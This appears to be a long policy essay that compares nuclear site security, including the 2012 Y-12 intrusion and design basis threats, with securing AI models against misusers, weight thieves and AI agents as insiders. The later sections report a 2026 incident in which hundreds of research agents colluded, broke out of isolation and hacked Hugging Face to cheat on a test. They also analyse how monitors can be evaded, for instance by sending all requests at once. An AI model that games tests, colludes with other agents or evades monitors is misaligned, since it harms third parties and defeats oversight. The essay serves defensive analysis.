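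A new alarm system had recently made the problem worse. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's audit *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), the site began switching to the new system, Argus, around the end of 2011 but kept many of the old sensors and wiring cabinets to save money. Argus was more sensitive than the old system, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when it came into use.

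By October 2011, staff had listed almost 200 problems with the new system, 36 of them critical to how it functioned. The project manager put them off until after the switch, and security officials were told not to raise them at daily project meetings. NNSA's managers told the auditors that they had to balance timely installation against the importance of each issue. This can be a fair argument about minor faults, but it is much weaker for faults the site itself had called critical.

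Installing Argus also took maintenance workers away from repairs, because the site had not hired more people to do both jobs. As the backlog grew, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to check alarms in areas where the camera was broken. This is reasonable for a night or two, but a guard is slower than a camera and has to be available and willing to go. On 28 July nobody sent one promptly. Officers also told the inspector general that they often learned a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

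In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because new technology was supposed to reduce the need for guards. The guard contractor ended nightly patrols of the interior, cut the number of roving patrols and announced plans to shed 70 staff. Meanwhile, broken cameras and extra false alarms gave the guards more to do. The contractor cancelled the job cuts after the intrusion.

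No single company was responsible for the result. B&W Y-12, which ran the plant, maintained the cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. A broken camera meant extra work for WSI, but B&W decided when to repair it. WSI raised many concerns about the new equipment, and a joint working group agreed that some were significant for security. B&W's project manager classed many of those as enhancements to address later.

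Federal officials at the site knew about the backlog. They and the contractors received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. The officials told the inspector general that they could not press for repairs as long as the contractor had identified each fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One said that equipment might never be repaired because of the cost, which would make the temporary measure permanent.

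Federal staff were following what people at NNSA called "eyes on, hands off" oversight, watching contractors but not telling them how to do their work. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led NNSA's review of its own organization, traced the practice partly to a 2010 Energy Department plan that promised contractors freedom from "excessive Federal oversight". She thought officials had misread or misapplied the plan. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told the House Armed Services Committee that none of the studies had blamed the department's revised rules. Both may be right, since staff could easily have taken a promise of less oversight as an instruction not to interfere, even if no rule said so.

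NNSA also based its ratings of the contractors on the site office's quarterly reports, which relied largely on the contractors' self-assessments. Before the intrusion, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the best performers in the weapons complex. According to Cooper, B&W had earned its full incentive fee of $51 million in fiscal year 2011.

Some officials above the site may have had less favorable information about its security. In September 2012, Oak Ridge Today cited a Washington Post report that government investigators had warned in classified reports nearly two years earlier of broken cameras, poor maintenance and badly trained guards. Poneman said the last full inspection, in 2008 and 2009, had revealed many of the problems. The site had not had a full force-on-force test since 2009, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists column.

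### The review of May 2012

Two months before the intrusion, a team from the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security visited Y-12 and wrote that its systems were highly likely to detect intruders. NNSA cited this finding in its comments on a draft of the inspector general's report. The inspector general did not dispute it but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system.

The department later disowned the review. Poneman told the House Armed Services Committee that the visit had dealt with a few narrow issues at the site's request, that senior managers had never approved the document, and that its author had received a formal reprimand. These are good reasons not to treat the review as an inspection, but they don't explain why NNSA was willing to use it as evidence in August 2012.

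The finding may have been correct on its own terms, because the alarms did sound. But the IAEA's definition of detection includes assessment, so by that definition Y-12 did not detect the activists at its fences.

A hypothetical example shows how much alarm assessment affects P(I). Suppose an intruder crosses three fences, each with a sensor that registers 95 percent of intruders early enough for guards to arrive in time. If staff correctly assess 90 percent of the resulting alarms and pass them on, each fence has an 85.5 percent chance of bringing the guards. The chance that all three fail is 0.145 cubed, or about 0.003, so P(I) is 0.997. If staff correctly assess and pass on only 10 percent, the chance at each fence falls to 9.5 percent and P(I) falls to 0.26.

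| Intruders each sensor registers | Alarms correctly assessed and passed on | P(I), if staff judge each alarm afresh | P(I), if one judgement settles all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.79 |

A team that tested only the sensors would give the first three rows the same good report. The site in the third row would gain little from perfect sensors, and a site with attentive staff would do well even with much worse ones. The last column is probably closer to what happened at Y-12, because an officer who has decided that an animal set off the first alarm is likely to think the same of the next two.

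NNSA appears to have recognized this weakness afterwards. According to Oak Ridge Today, an official wrote in a letter demanding that B&W justify keeping its contract that the plans for responding to multiple alarms were inadequate. Several alarms in a row along one line of approach should be stronger evidence of an intruder than a single alarm, so they deserve a faster response.

### Whether the uranium was in danger

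Poneman told the House Armed Services Committee that the intrusion was unacceptable but that the uranium itself was "very, very well defended". The activists had only reached the outside of a thick-walled building, and more barriers and armed guards stood between them and the material. On this view, the outer layers of protection failed, but the intrusion did not test the inner ones.

Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, stressed at the same hearing that the result could have been a tragedy if the three had been armed and had malicious intent. Anyone with bolt cutters, pacifist or not, could have reached the same wall without interference.

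These two views are compatible, and much depends on how long an attacker would have needed after reaching the wall. Suppose, with invented figures, that crossing the fences takes four minutes, entering the building and completing the attack takes ten, and guards need eight minutes to respond in force. The guards would have six minutes to spare if called when the attackers reached the first fence, and two if called when they reached the wall. A site's perimeter defenses can therefore fail completely without the site losing its uranium, if guards respond quickly enough from then on.

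The response on 28 July was slow. In the example, if confusion added five minutes, guards called at the fence would still arrive with a minute to spare, but guards called at the wall would be three minutes late. The inner defences also relied partly on the same people as the outer ones. The officer who missed the activists on camera was stationed inside the uranium building.

An armed assault on the building would have been much harder to mistake for maintenance than hammering and singing. The guards might have fought well once they knew they were under attack, and the lockdown shows that they had the forces to do so. There is no public evidence that anyone could have taken uranium that night. But Poneman was asking Congress to trust inner layers of security that the intrusion had not tested, and the department's reasons for trusting the outer layers had been equally untested.

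### What the intrusion says about the method

The intrusion is weak evidence about whether Y-12's DBT was demanding enough. Three people with hand tools were far less capable than the attackers the Energy Department expected its sites to defeat. A tougher DBT would not have gotten the cameras repaired, and it might have led the site to buy more sensitive sensors, which could have caused even more false alarms.

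The intrusion shows that a site can fail against an attacker well below its DBT. Trained attackers could have copied what the activists, one of whom was 82, did, so the perimeter could not have been much more effective against them. Even if a government has screened protesters out of its DBT, guards still have to detect them, because someone cutting a fence in the dark could be a protester or the first member of an armed team.

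It is harder to say whether path analysis failed at Y-12, because the site's scores are secret. Analysts may have given this route a high P(I), using the detection rates of working equipment. If so, the formulas were right but their inputs were out of date. In a 2005 review of NNSA's security, Admiral Richard Mies had recommended that sites address this problem by regularly comparing their false alarm rates with the credit their vulnerability assessments gave to the alarms. Major General Donald Alston, one of three experts who reviewed the department's security after the intrusion, told the House Armed Services Committee that this recommendation was among those that still seemed relevant.

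The daily list of broken equipment would have served the same purpose if anyone had used it in the calculation. An analyst could have removed each broken camera from the model, entered a realistic time for a guard to go and look, and seen which routes had become weak.

The activists also crossed where the fixed camera was broken, though nothing in the public accounts suggests that they knew it was. They may have been lucky, or they might have got through elsewhere too, since 62 cameras needed replacing after the intrusion, according to Poneman. The second possibility would be worse, because an attacker would not have needed inside knowledge to find a weak route.

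One intrusion is weak evidence of how often a site would fail. The manager of the invented site above might be 99 percent sure that staff handle nine alarms in ten correctly, and allow a 1 percent chance that they handle only one in ten. If intruders then get through, and staff judge each alarm independently, the manager's confidence in the staff should fall to about 29 percent. If staff make one judgement about all three alarms, that confidence should fall only to about 92 percent, because even staff who handle nine alarms in ten correctly would miss one intruder in ten. The findings about cameras, patrols and false alarms are therefore better evidence that Y-12 was badly protected than the fact that three people got in.

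### The trial and the appeal

Prosecutors first charged the three with misdemeanour trespassing and with damaging government property. When they refused to plead guilty, the government replaced the trespassing charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them on both counts in May 2013. In February 2014 a judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and the two men to 62 months each, and ordered them to pay $52,953 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2014).

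On 8 May 2015 the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one and sent the case back for resentencing on the remaining count. Sabotage requires intent to interfere with the national defence. The majority took this to mean that the defendants must have wanted to impair the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, or known that they were practically certain to do so.

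The government argued that the activists knew they would disrupt the plant and that they wanted nuclear disarmament. The court answered that Y-12 held no nuclear weapons and that the government had not shown that a temporary shutdown would affect the arsenal. Disarmament was their motive, but when they hung the banners they intended to protest. The judges contrasted them with activists in an earlier case who had used a jackhammer on the lid of a missile silo. The judges also said that someone who blew up a building where Y-12 made weapons components could be guilty of sabotage.

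The court considered what these three people meant to do and what they could have expected to result, so its ruling does not settle whether the uranium was at risk. A finding that they were harmless does not show that the next group to reach the wall would also be harmless.

### Who paid for the failure

Y-12 stopped nuclear operations for about two weeks. Huotari (2012) reported in *Federal official says Y-12 security breach demands swift, strong action* that the guards involved were suspended and the site added patrols. B&W's president and chief operating officer lost their posts, as did the guard company's general manager and two members of his team. Poneman said the department had also removed three senior security officials at headquarters and two federal officials at the site.

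Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee's panel on strategic forces, did not think this was enough. He said the department and its contractors had fired only a few guards, while federal officials had moved to other jobs or retired. He contrasted this with the Air Force, whose secretary and chief of staff had lost their jobs after its nuclear security failures in 2007 and 2008.

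Kirk Garland was the first guard to reach the activists. POGO's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* quotes a document that accuses him of "blatant disregard for the seriousness of the situation", which he denied. Rice told POGO that she never saw him take his eyes off the group, which conflicts with the inspector general's account. Garland was not responsible for the broken cameras or the missing barrier, and the activists had reached the building before he arrived.

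NNSA put the guards under the plant operator's contract, so that one company was responsible for both the guards and the equipment. B&W ended WSI's contract, and NNSA later chose a new operator for the plant. B&W lost its entire security fee for that year and part of its remaining fee. It still received about 60 percent of its total award fee, which Cooper put at $36 million, because the contract also paid for production and other work. Immediate repairs and other corrections cost about $13.7 million in fiscal year 2012.

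### Reforms and the 2015 audit

The most useful changes were to how NNSA found problems. Following Finan's recommendations, it introduced three levels of checking: the contractor's self-assessment, testing by NNSA's security office, and independent inspections by the Office of Health, Safety and Security. Inspectors also began running more tests with little or no notice. NNSA planned a central team to work with each site on its vulnerability analysis, because sites had been using very different approaches.

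The department also reviewed its other sites that held the most sensitive nuclear material. Four security experts from the NRC helped, and officials briefed the energy secretary on the results in December 2012.

Alston and the two other outside experts, former Lockheed Martin chief executive Norman Augustine and former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, sent their advice the same month. POGO's *Experts Recommend Federalizing Guard Forces at DOE Nuclear Weapons Facilities* reported that they recommended making the guards federal employees. Alston told Congress that this would make sense operationally but would not change the culture on its own. Poneman would not commit the department to the change, citing the budget and the risk of labour disputes. Augustine argued that the department needed better inspections rather than more of them, because too many tests checked whether equipment met its specification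 and not whether it would work in practice.

New equipment and contracts did not immediately change the guards' habits. In 2013, after the activists' conviction, an unauthorized motorist said that officers had waved her through the main entrance. Federal officials confirmed that security staff had not followed procedure, and three officers and a supervisor were suspended, according to Oak Ridge Today.

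In August 2013, Y-12 described its continuing work to reduce false alarms and its plan for a smaller perimeter that would be cheaper and easier to maintain (*Y-12 wants to have best security in nation's nuclear weapons enterprise*, Oak Ridge Today). A shorter fence makes sense for a site that has struggled to keep its sensors and cameras working.

The 2015 audit found that the alarm problem continued after the intrusion. Y-12 had finished installing Argus in 2013, on schedule and within budget, for more than $50 million. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 percent of the alarms that operators handled in an average month. Operators told the auditors that these alarms distracted them from their work.

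Much of the trouble still came from the old sensors. NNSA was replacing those with the worst records, but it had no detailed plan or schedule for the remaining upgrades. The maps on the alarm station's screens had also shown unnecessary details, such as parking lots, and used different place names from the previous system, which slowed operators down. The site had fixed many of the maps, but nearly half of the significant problems with the system remained when the auditors checked.

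A review commissioned by the site estimated that meeting all its security needs would cost about $300 million. NNSA said the true cost was unknown. Site officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they would use extra staff, at significant additional cost, to make up for the system's shortcomings until the money was available.

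## Defining the attacker that AI safeguards must withstand

AI developers have no design basis threat (DBT). Each company writes its own safety policy, with its own view of whom it is protecting against. A DBT for an AI developer would have to cover three very different attackers.

A misuser is an outsider who tries to get a model that the company offers to customers to help with something harmful, such as making a biological weapon. A thief wants the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, because a copy would let him run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. The AI system could also act against its operator, using access that the operator gave it.

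One description could not fit all three adversaries, because a misuser may need only an account and patience, a thief may need a team of hackers or a bribed employee, and the AI system is already inside. The IAEA's rule that an adversary's attributes should realistically occur together is a good reason to write three separate threat statements. The threats still affect each other, because a thief who gets the weights no longer has to deal with the safeguards against misuse.

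### Grading thieves by people, time and money

The closest equivalent to a DBT for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organization RAND (2024). The study sorts attacks into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC) and matches each grade with a security level (SL) that would probably stop most attacks of that grade.

| Grade | Effort comparable to | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
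|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
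| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack, from password guessing to a military takeover. It then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each grade of attacker. RAND assumed that the victim had only ordinary, widely available defences, much as the IAEA has analysts disregard a site's existing defences. Each security level corresponds to a grade of attacker, and a protective measure generally belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it prevents.

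RAND says that a system at SL3 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. The feasibility scores also describe a single operation, whereas the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a developer faces ten operations in a year and has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one, it has only a 35 percent chance of stopping them all, and the thief needs only one success. A threat statement for weights should therefore include the expected number of attempts, which the IAEA's model DBT leaves out.

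OC3 covers both outside hackers and insiders because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. But the hackers in its definition start with no access, and the insider has few resources, so the definition does not describe ten hackers working with an employee. The American nuclear DBT does include outsiders working with insiders. RAND acknowledges the problem by listing bribery among the attacks it considers, but a developer that adopted OC3 as its threat statement should add the combination explicitly.

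In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the RAND scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They kept the five grades unchanged and listed 44 kinds of attack, six of them specific to this knowledge. Their experts rated spying through people as highly feasible at every grade, since an employee can give away a technique in a short conversation, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A company may reasonably defend its weights and its techniques against different attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques.

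### Whom the developers' policies cover

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include measures against misuse, and eleven include protection for model weights. Far fewer treat the AI system as a possible adversary. Google DeepMind lists misalignment among its threats, and Naver and xAI list loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon list the automation of AI research, which is a dangerous ability but doesn't describe an attacker.

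Several policies describe the people whom a model might help to make biological or chemical weapons.

| Developer | Less capable users | More capable users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Moderately resourced state programmes |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Experts developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Well-resourced groups with high skill |

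These descriptions resemble a DBT, but developers use them to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The descriptions therefore cover the people the model would help, not the people the safeguards must stop. Someone who knows little biology may be very good at getting a model to break its rules, or may know someone who is. A DBT for misuse would need separate rows for subject knowledge, skill at getting round safeguards, time, money and number of accounts. RAND's scale can't supply these rows because the study excluded misuse through legitimate access.

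Small changes in wording can remove an attacker from the scope of a policy on theft. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. ASL-3 does not cover the same attackers as RAND's SL3, although a reader could easily assume it does. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and RAND's example of one is a senior member of the research team.

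Anthropic has since restructured the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. An appendix covers the ASL levels.

OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, welcomes the principle but finds the details vague or missing. It judges the leading developers' security to be roughly at SL3, which would mean they can't be expected to stop intelligence agencies.

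That judgement may be generous, because SL3 requires a developer's suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. According to the same commentary, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 using access that the company had given a contractor.

### The IAEA's five tasks, applied to stolen weights

RAND's interviews, six of them with government security specialists, are a partial public substitute for a national threat assessment. In the United States, the work on the IAEA's five tasks is divided like this:

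| Task | What it means for weights | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Decide who could steal the weights and might want to | Each developer |
| Collating | Group the possible thieves into types | RAND, though nobody has to use its grades |
| Adjusting for policy | Decide how much protection the public needs and who pays | No public authority; each developer weighs its own costs |
| Tailoring | Fit the threat to a company's models, offices and suppliers | Each developer |
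| Finalizing | Consult those affected, then make the result binding | No public authority |

Excluding groups that lack a motive would rule out few capable attackers, because stolen model weights are worth so much. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model costs a fraction of a cent for about a thousand words. Any state or company that wants an advanced model therefore has a reason to steal one. An employee who believes that models should be public might also steal one, without being paid.

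Developers are best placed to do this tailoring because they know where their weights are. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and customers' own premises. The most dangerous copy may be an internal one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep research versions without safeguards, and some that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. It proposes that developers list all their internal models and protect the riskier ones against at least OC4.

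The lack of a public authority matters most in deciding how strong a thief to plan for. A developer can estimate what a theft would cost its own business, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, therefore argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem.

Laws have so far only partly addressed this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer writes its own. If a company left foreign intelligence services out of the attackers its framework covers, the omission would be public, but nobody else would have to address it.

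### Attackers beyond a company's means

An OC5 operation, with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars, is the AI industry's equivalent of an attack by foreign commandos. The state could take the main responsibility for stopping it, as it does in nuclear security, but most of its help would have to come before the attack, as intelligence, staff vetting and testing. Soldiers may reach a reactor before a saboteur finishes, but they can't do much about someone copying files from another continent, and once he has a copy, nobody can be sure of getting every duplicate back.

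Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear sites, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs a capable lead organization, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a means of enforcing it. When any of these is weak, more companies fail to comply. The study compares four options for AI:

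| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Keeps industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but the reasoning is sound. A company can give up federal contracts or an industry certificate if the requirements become too expensive, so whoever runs those schemes has to keep them tolerable. Mitch and colleagues think legally enforced standards have the most potential to protect against nation-states. They would have Congress create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect developers, test their defences and suspend their operations.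 Whether this is worth the burden depends, in their view, on how much harm people expect from advanced AI.

Companies may be unable to stop a nation-state even if a law requires them to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some measures in the top two levels, such as government-standard vetting and shielded facilities, may be impossible without government help. The measures would also change how a company works. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes SL5 facilities for running trained models, with limited connectivity and fixed software. Those limits might suit a finished model, but researchers who change their software every day would find it very hard to work under them.

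The American nuclear rules may leave too much to government forces. An AI law could make the opposite mistake by making companies responsible for stopping foreign intelligence services when they can't. It would be better to divide responsibility between developers and the government in writing. Developers might be responsible for everything up to OC3 now, and for OC4 once the government has given them the necessary intelligence and vetting, while the government would state what it will do about OC5. Taxpayers would then pay to protect very valuable private property, which is easier to justify if a theft would endanger the public and not only the company's profits.

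### The AI system as an insider

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, often with its own login. It can have the access, knowledge and sometimes the authority that make human insiders dangerous. A developer can test a model thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with a person. But the developer may then run thousands of copies at once, and they will probably all share any fault the model has.

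In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from outside systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

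#### Numbers

Governments have to use intelligence to estimate the number of attackers in a nuclear DBT. An AI developer can look up how many agents it is running, because it starts them itself, but deciding how many to treat as one group is difficult. OpenAI's plan to isolate its agents amounted to assuming that each would act alone.

Isolation is a defence, so by the IAEA's rule a threat statement shouldn't assume that it works. The statement should count every agent that could reach the others if the isolation failed. The number of agents made a difference in July, since METR judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. The group's 1,200 agents outnumbered the thousand specialists in an OC5 operation, but that alone doesn't make them equivalent to one. They had no state infrastructure behind them, and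 they sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict.

#### Coordination

A human insider takes a serious risk when looking for an accomplice, because most colleagues would refuse and might report him. These agents found accomplices much more easily. Of 533 agents already in contact before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined, although agents recognized that the activity was outside their assigned task. A two-person rule that paired copies of the same model would therefore provide weak protection.

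The figure does not apply to AI agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the group. Those that did had often received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had already spent hours cooperating on ways to cheat.

A threat statement should still specify whether agents can recruit others, divide up work and make sacrifices for the group. Some agents in July ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the other agents. This willingness to sacrifice is the nearest equivalent to the row for willingness to die in a nuclear DBT.

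#### Aims

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could cheat on it. An analyst whose list of possible attackers included only AI systems seeking power or trying to escape would have missed them. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) had already described this pattern, in which agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

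The threat statement should include the attacker's aims because they help a developer predict what agents will go after and suggest remedies, such as removing impossible tasks from tests. But aims are a poor reason to exclude an AI system from the threat. The fences at Y-12 had to work against protesters as well as terrorists, and Hugging Face suffered a real break-in regardless of what the agents wanted.

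The evidence about aims is also weaker than the evidence about numbers. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on other AI agents to read most of them. METR warns that these reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and may have made those agents' reasoning look better than it was. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

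### Whether an AI threat statement could stay current

The most obvious objection is that AI changes so quickly that a statement written for one year's systems could be badly wrong by the next. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. If that continued, they would grow eightfold in 12 months and about 23-fold in 18, the shortest and longest intervals the IAEA suggests between reviews.

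The authority could shorten the interval between reviews. With a review every three months, the measure would rise by about 70 percent between reviews, and the authority could also order one after any serious incident or major model release. Defences are harder to speed up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may eventually need the highest levels to start planning buildings, vetting and supplier checks now, because these can take years. To guide that planning, the authority would have to describe the attacker it expects to exist several years from now. The IAEA permits allowances for future threats, but the forecast could be too high or too low, and an overestimate would make developers pay for defences they don't need.

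Attackers also become more capable as their tools improve. OpenAI expects criminals and other outside attackers to use groups of agents like those in July, and calls this a credible near-term threat (*Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). This prediction is reasonable because other developers' models will probably reach the same level, although OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own failure as a change in the threat everyone faces.

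RAND's scale can account for this in principle, because it rates an operation by how many people's work it equals. Ten criminals whose agents do the work of 90 more specialists might move from OC3 towards OC4, though they would still lack a state's legal cover and access to communications networks. The scale's labels would then be misleading, since a developer at SL3 could no longer expect to stop every "cybercrime syndicate". Each review would need to check which real groups belong in which grade, even if the grades stay the same.

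A related problem can arise in policies on misuse if developers measure a new model's help against what last year's models already offered. Each step could look small while the total became dangerous. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, avoids this by comparing the help its models give novices with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

The objection that developers would be writing their own DBT is harder to answer. RAND warned in 2024 that one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could have consequences far beyond its own company. Scales written by outside organizations also depend on the industry. Of RAND's 32 experts, 14 worked for leading AI developers. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because few other people know how these companies store and use their models. But a developer that writes its own DBT can switch to a weaker attacker when defending against a stronger one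 becomes expensive.

Competition adds to the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it justified the change mainly by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections while others did not. This may be true, and it is a strong argument for having someone else set the threat. If every developer in a country had to defend against the same attacker, none would fall behind a domestic rival by doing so. Foreign competitors would remain a problem unless their governments set a similar standard.

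Having an outside authority define the threat would not remove industry influence, as the dispute over the weapons in the NRC's DBT shows. An authority for AI could reduce that influence by taking developers' advice on how their systems work, but not on how strong an attacker they can afford to stop. It could also publish the grade of attacker that each developer must stop and keep the details secret, much as the NRC publishes only part of its DBT. Outsiders could then see which attackers the government had made its own responsibility and ask what it was doing about them.

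## Scoring AI safeguards by time and route

After a developer decides which attackers to defend against, it has to find out whether its safeguards would stop them. Path analysis scores a nuclear site by comparing the time an attacker still needs after being detected with the time guards take to arrive. The same comparison works for a misuser who needs many answers from a model, because each request takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice him. But the inputs are harder to measure, and a failed attempt has much milder consequences for a misuser than for an intruder.

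### Matching the parts

| At a nuclear site | For a deployed model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor detects the intruder | An automatic monitor flags a request or an answer | Close |
| An operator assesses the alarm | A person reviews the flag | Close |
| Fences and doors delay the intruder | Refusals and account checks slow the misuser down | Loose |
| Guards arrive and stop him | The developer bans the account, fixes the weakness or shuts the model down | Loose |

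A monitor is usually another AI model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs, and it behaves much like a fence sensor. Testers can measure what share of harmful requests it flags. If the developer makes it more sensitive, it flags more harmless requests too.

Those false alarms make human review as fragile as it was at Y-12. Suppose a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Reviewers would then get 10,000 false flags a day. Dismissing them at ten minutes each would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts.

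The concept of delay fits AI safeguards less well. A steel door delays each thief by about the same amount of time. A model's refusal might delay a skilled person for days, but if he publishes what he learned, it may delay nobody else until the developer fixes the weakness. Account checks also come before the first request, when there is no activity to monitor. A nuclear analysis would treat them like an outer door with no sensor, because delay before detection hardly counts. They mainly help by slowing down someone who has already been caught once.

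Response differs most between nuclear sites and AI services. A ban stops an account almost instantly and without a fight, so the probability of neutralization, P(N), is close to 1 against the account. It is lower against the person, who remains free and keeps the answers he already has. AI developers also have two responses that guards at a nuclear site have no equivalent for. A fix works against everyone who uses the same method, and a shutdown stops every misuser at once but also cuts off every honest customer.

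### A misuser who needs 40 answers

In a hypothetical example, a misuser needs 40 answers for a harmful project and gets one every three minutes, so he finishes in two hours. The monitor has a 0.05 probability of flagging each request as it arrives. Reviewing a flag and banning the account takes 30 minutes.

He sends his 30th request after 87 minutes. A flag on it leads to a ban at 117 minutes, just before he finishes. A flag on the 31st comes three minutes later, and the ban arrives too late to deny him anything. The 30th request is therefore the critical detection point. If the monitor's chances of flagging each request are independent, then:

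P(I) = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

A monitor that catches only 1 in 20 harmful requests would still stop almost four in five misusers, because each one has to get many harmful requests past it.

| Change | Requests on which a flag is timely | P(I) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.79 |
| Review takes 10 minutes | 37 | 0.85 |
| Review takes 60 minutes | 20 | 0.64 |
| Monitor flags 10 percent of requests | 30 | 0.96 |
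| Reviewers wrongly dismiss half the flags | 30 | 0.53 |
| Refusals force him to send two requests for every answer | 70 | 0.97 |
| He sends all 40 requests at once | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor misses or catches all his requests together | 30 | 0.05 |

Refusals help by more than the delay they add, because each extra request gives the monitor another chance to detect the adversary. Making him ask twice for each answer raises P(I) to 0.97, while doubling the time per answer from three minutes to six would raise it only to 0.83. A fence with a sensor on every strand would work the same way, since cutting each strand would take time and risk detection.

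When all the requests arrive together, the adversary has every answer long before anyone finishes reviewing the first flag. Faster reviewers wouldn't change this unless they could finish within three minutes. Limiting how quickly an account can get answers would restore the original score, so it would help more here than a better monitor. The developer could also filter each answer automatically before releasing it, which would cut the response time to almost nothing for answers the filter recognizes.

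The last row of the table shows the shared-fault problem again. A monitor that doesn't recognize a subject, or a way of phrasing things, may miss the 40th request for the same reason it missed the first. Real monitors probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose one flags 10 percent of requests from half of all misusers and none from the other half. It still flags 5 percent on average, but P(I) is 0.48 instead of 0.79. A developer that reports only an average flag rate leaves out the most important number, which is how much the rate varies between misusers.

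Reviewing only accounts with at least two flags would save reviewers a lot of work. If honest users each send 40 requests and the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, about 3.9 percent of them would get at least one flag and fewer than 0.1 percent would get two or more. But P(I) for the misuser would fall to 0.45, because the second flag would often come too late to stop him. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many reviewers the developer has and whether they would read 10,000 flags a day carefully.

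### Trying again

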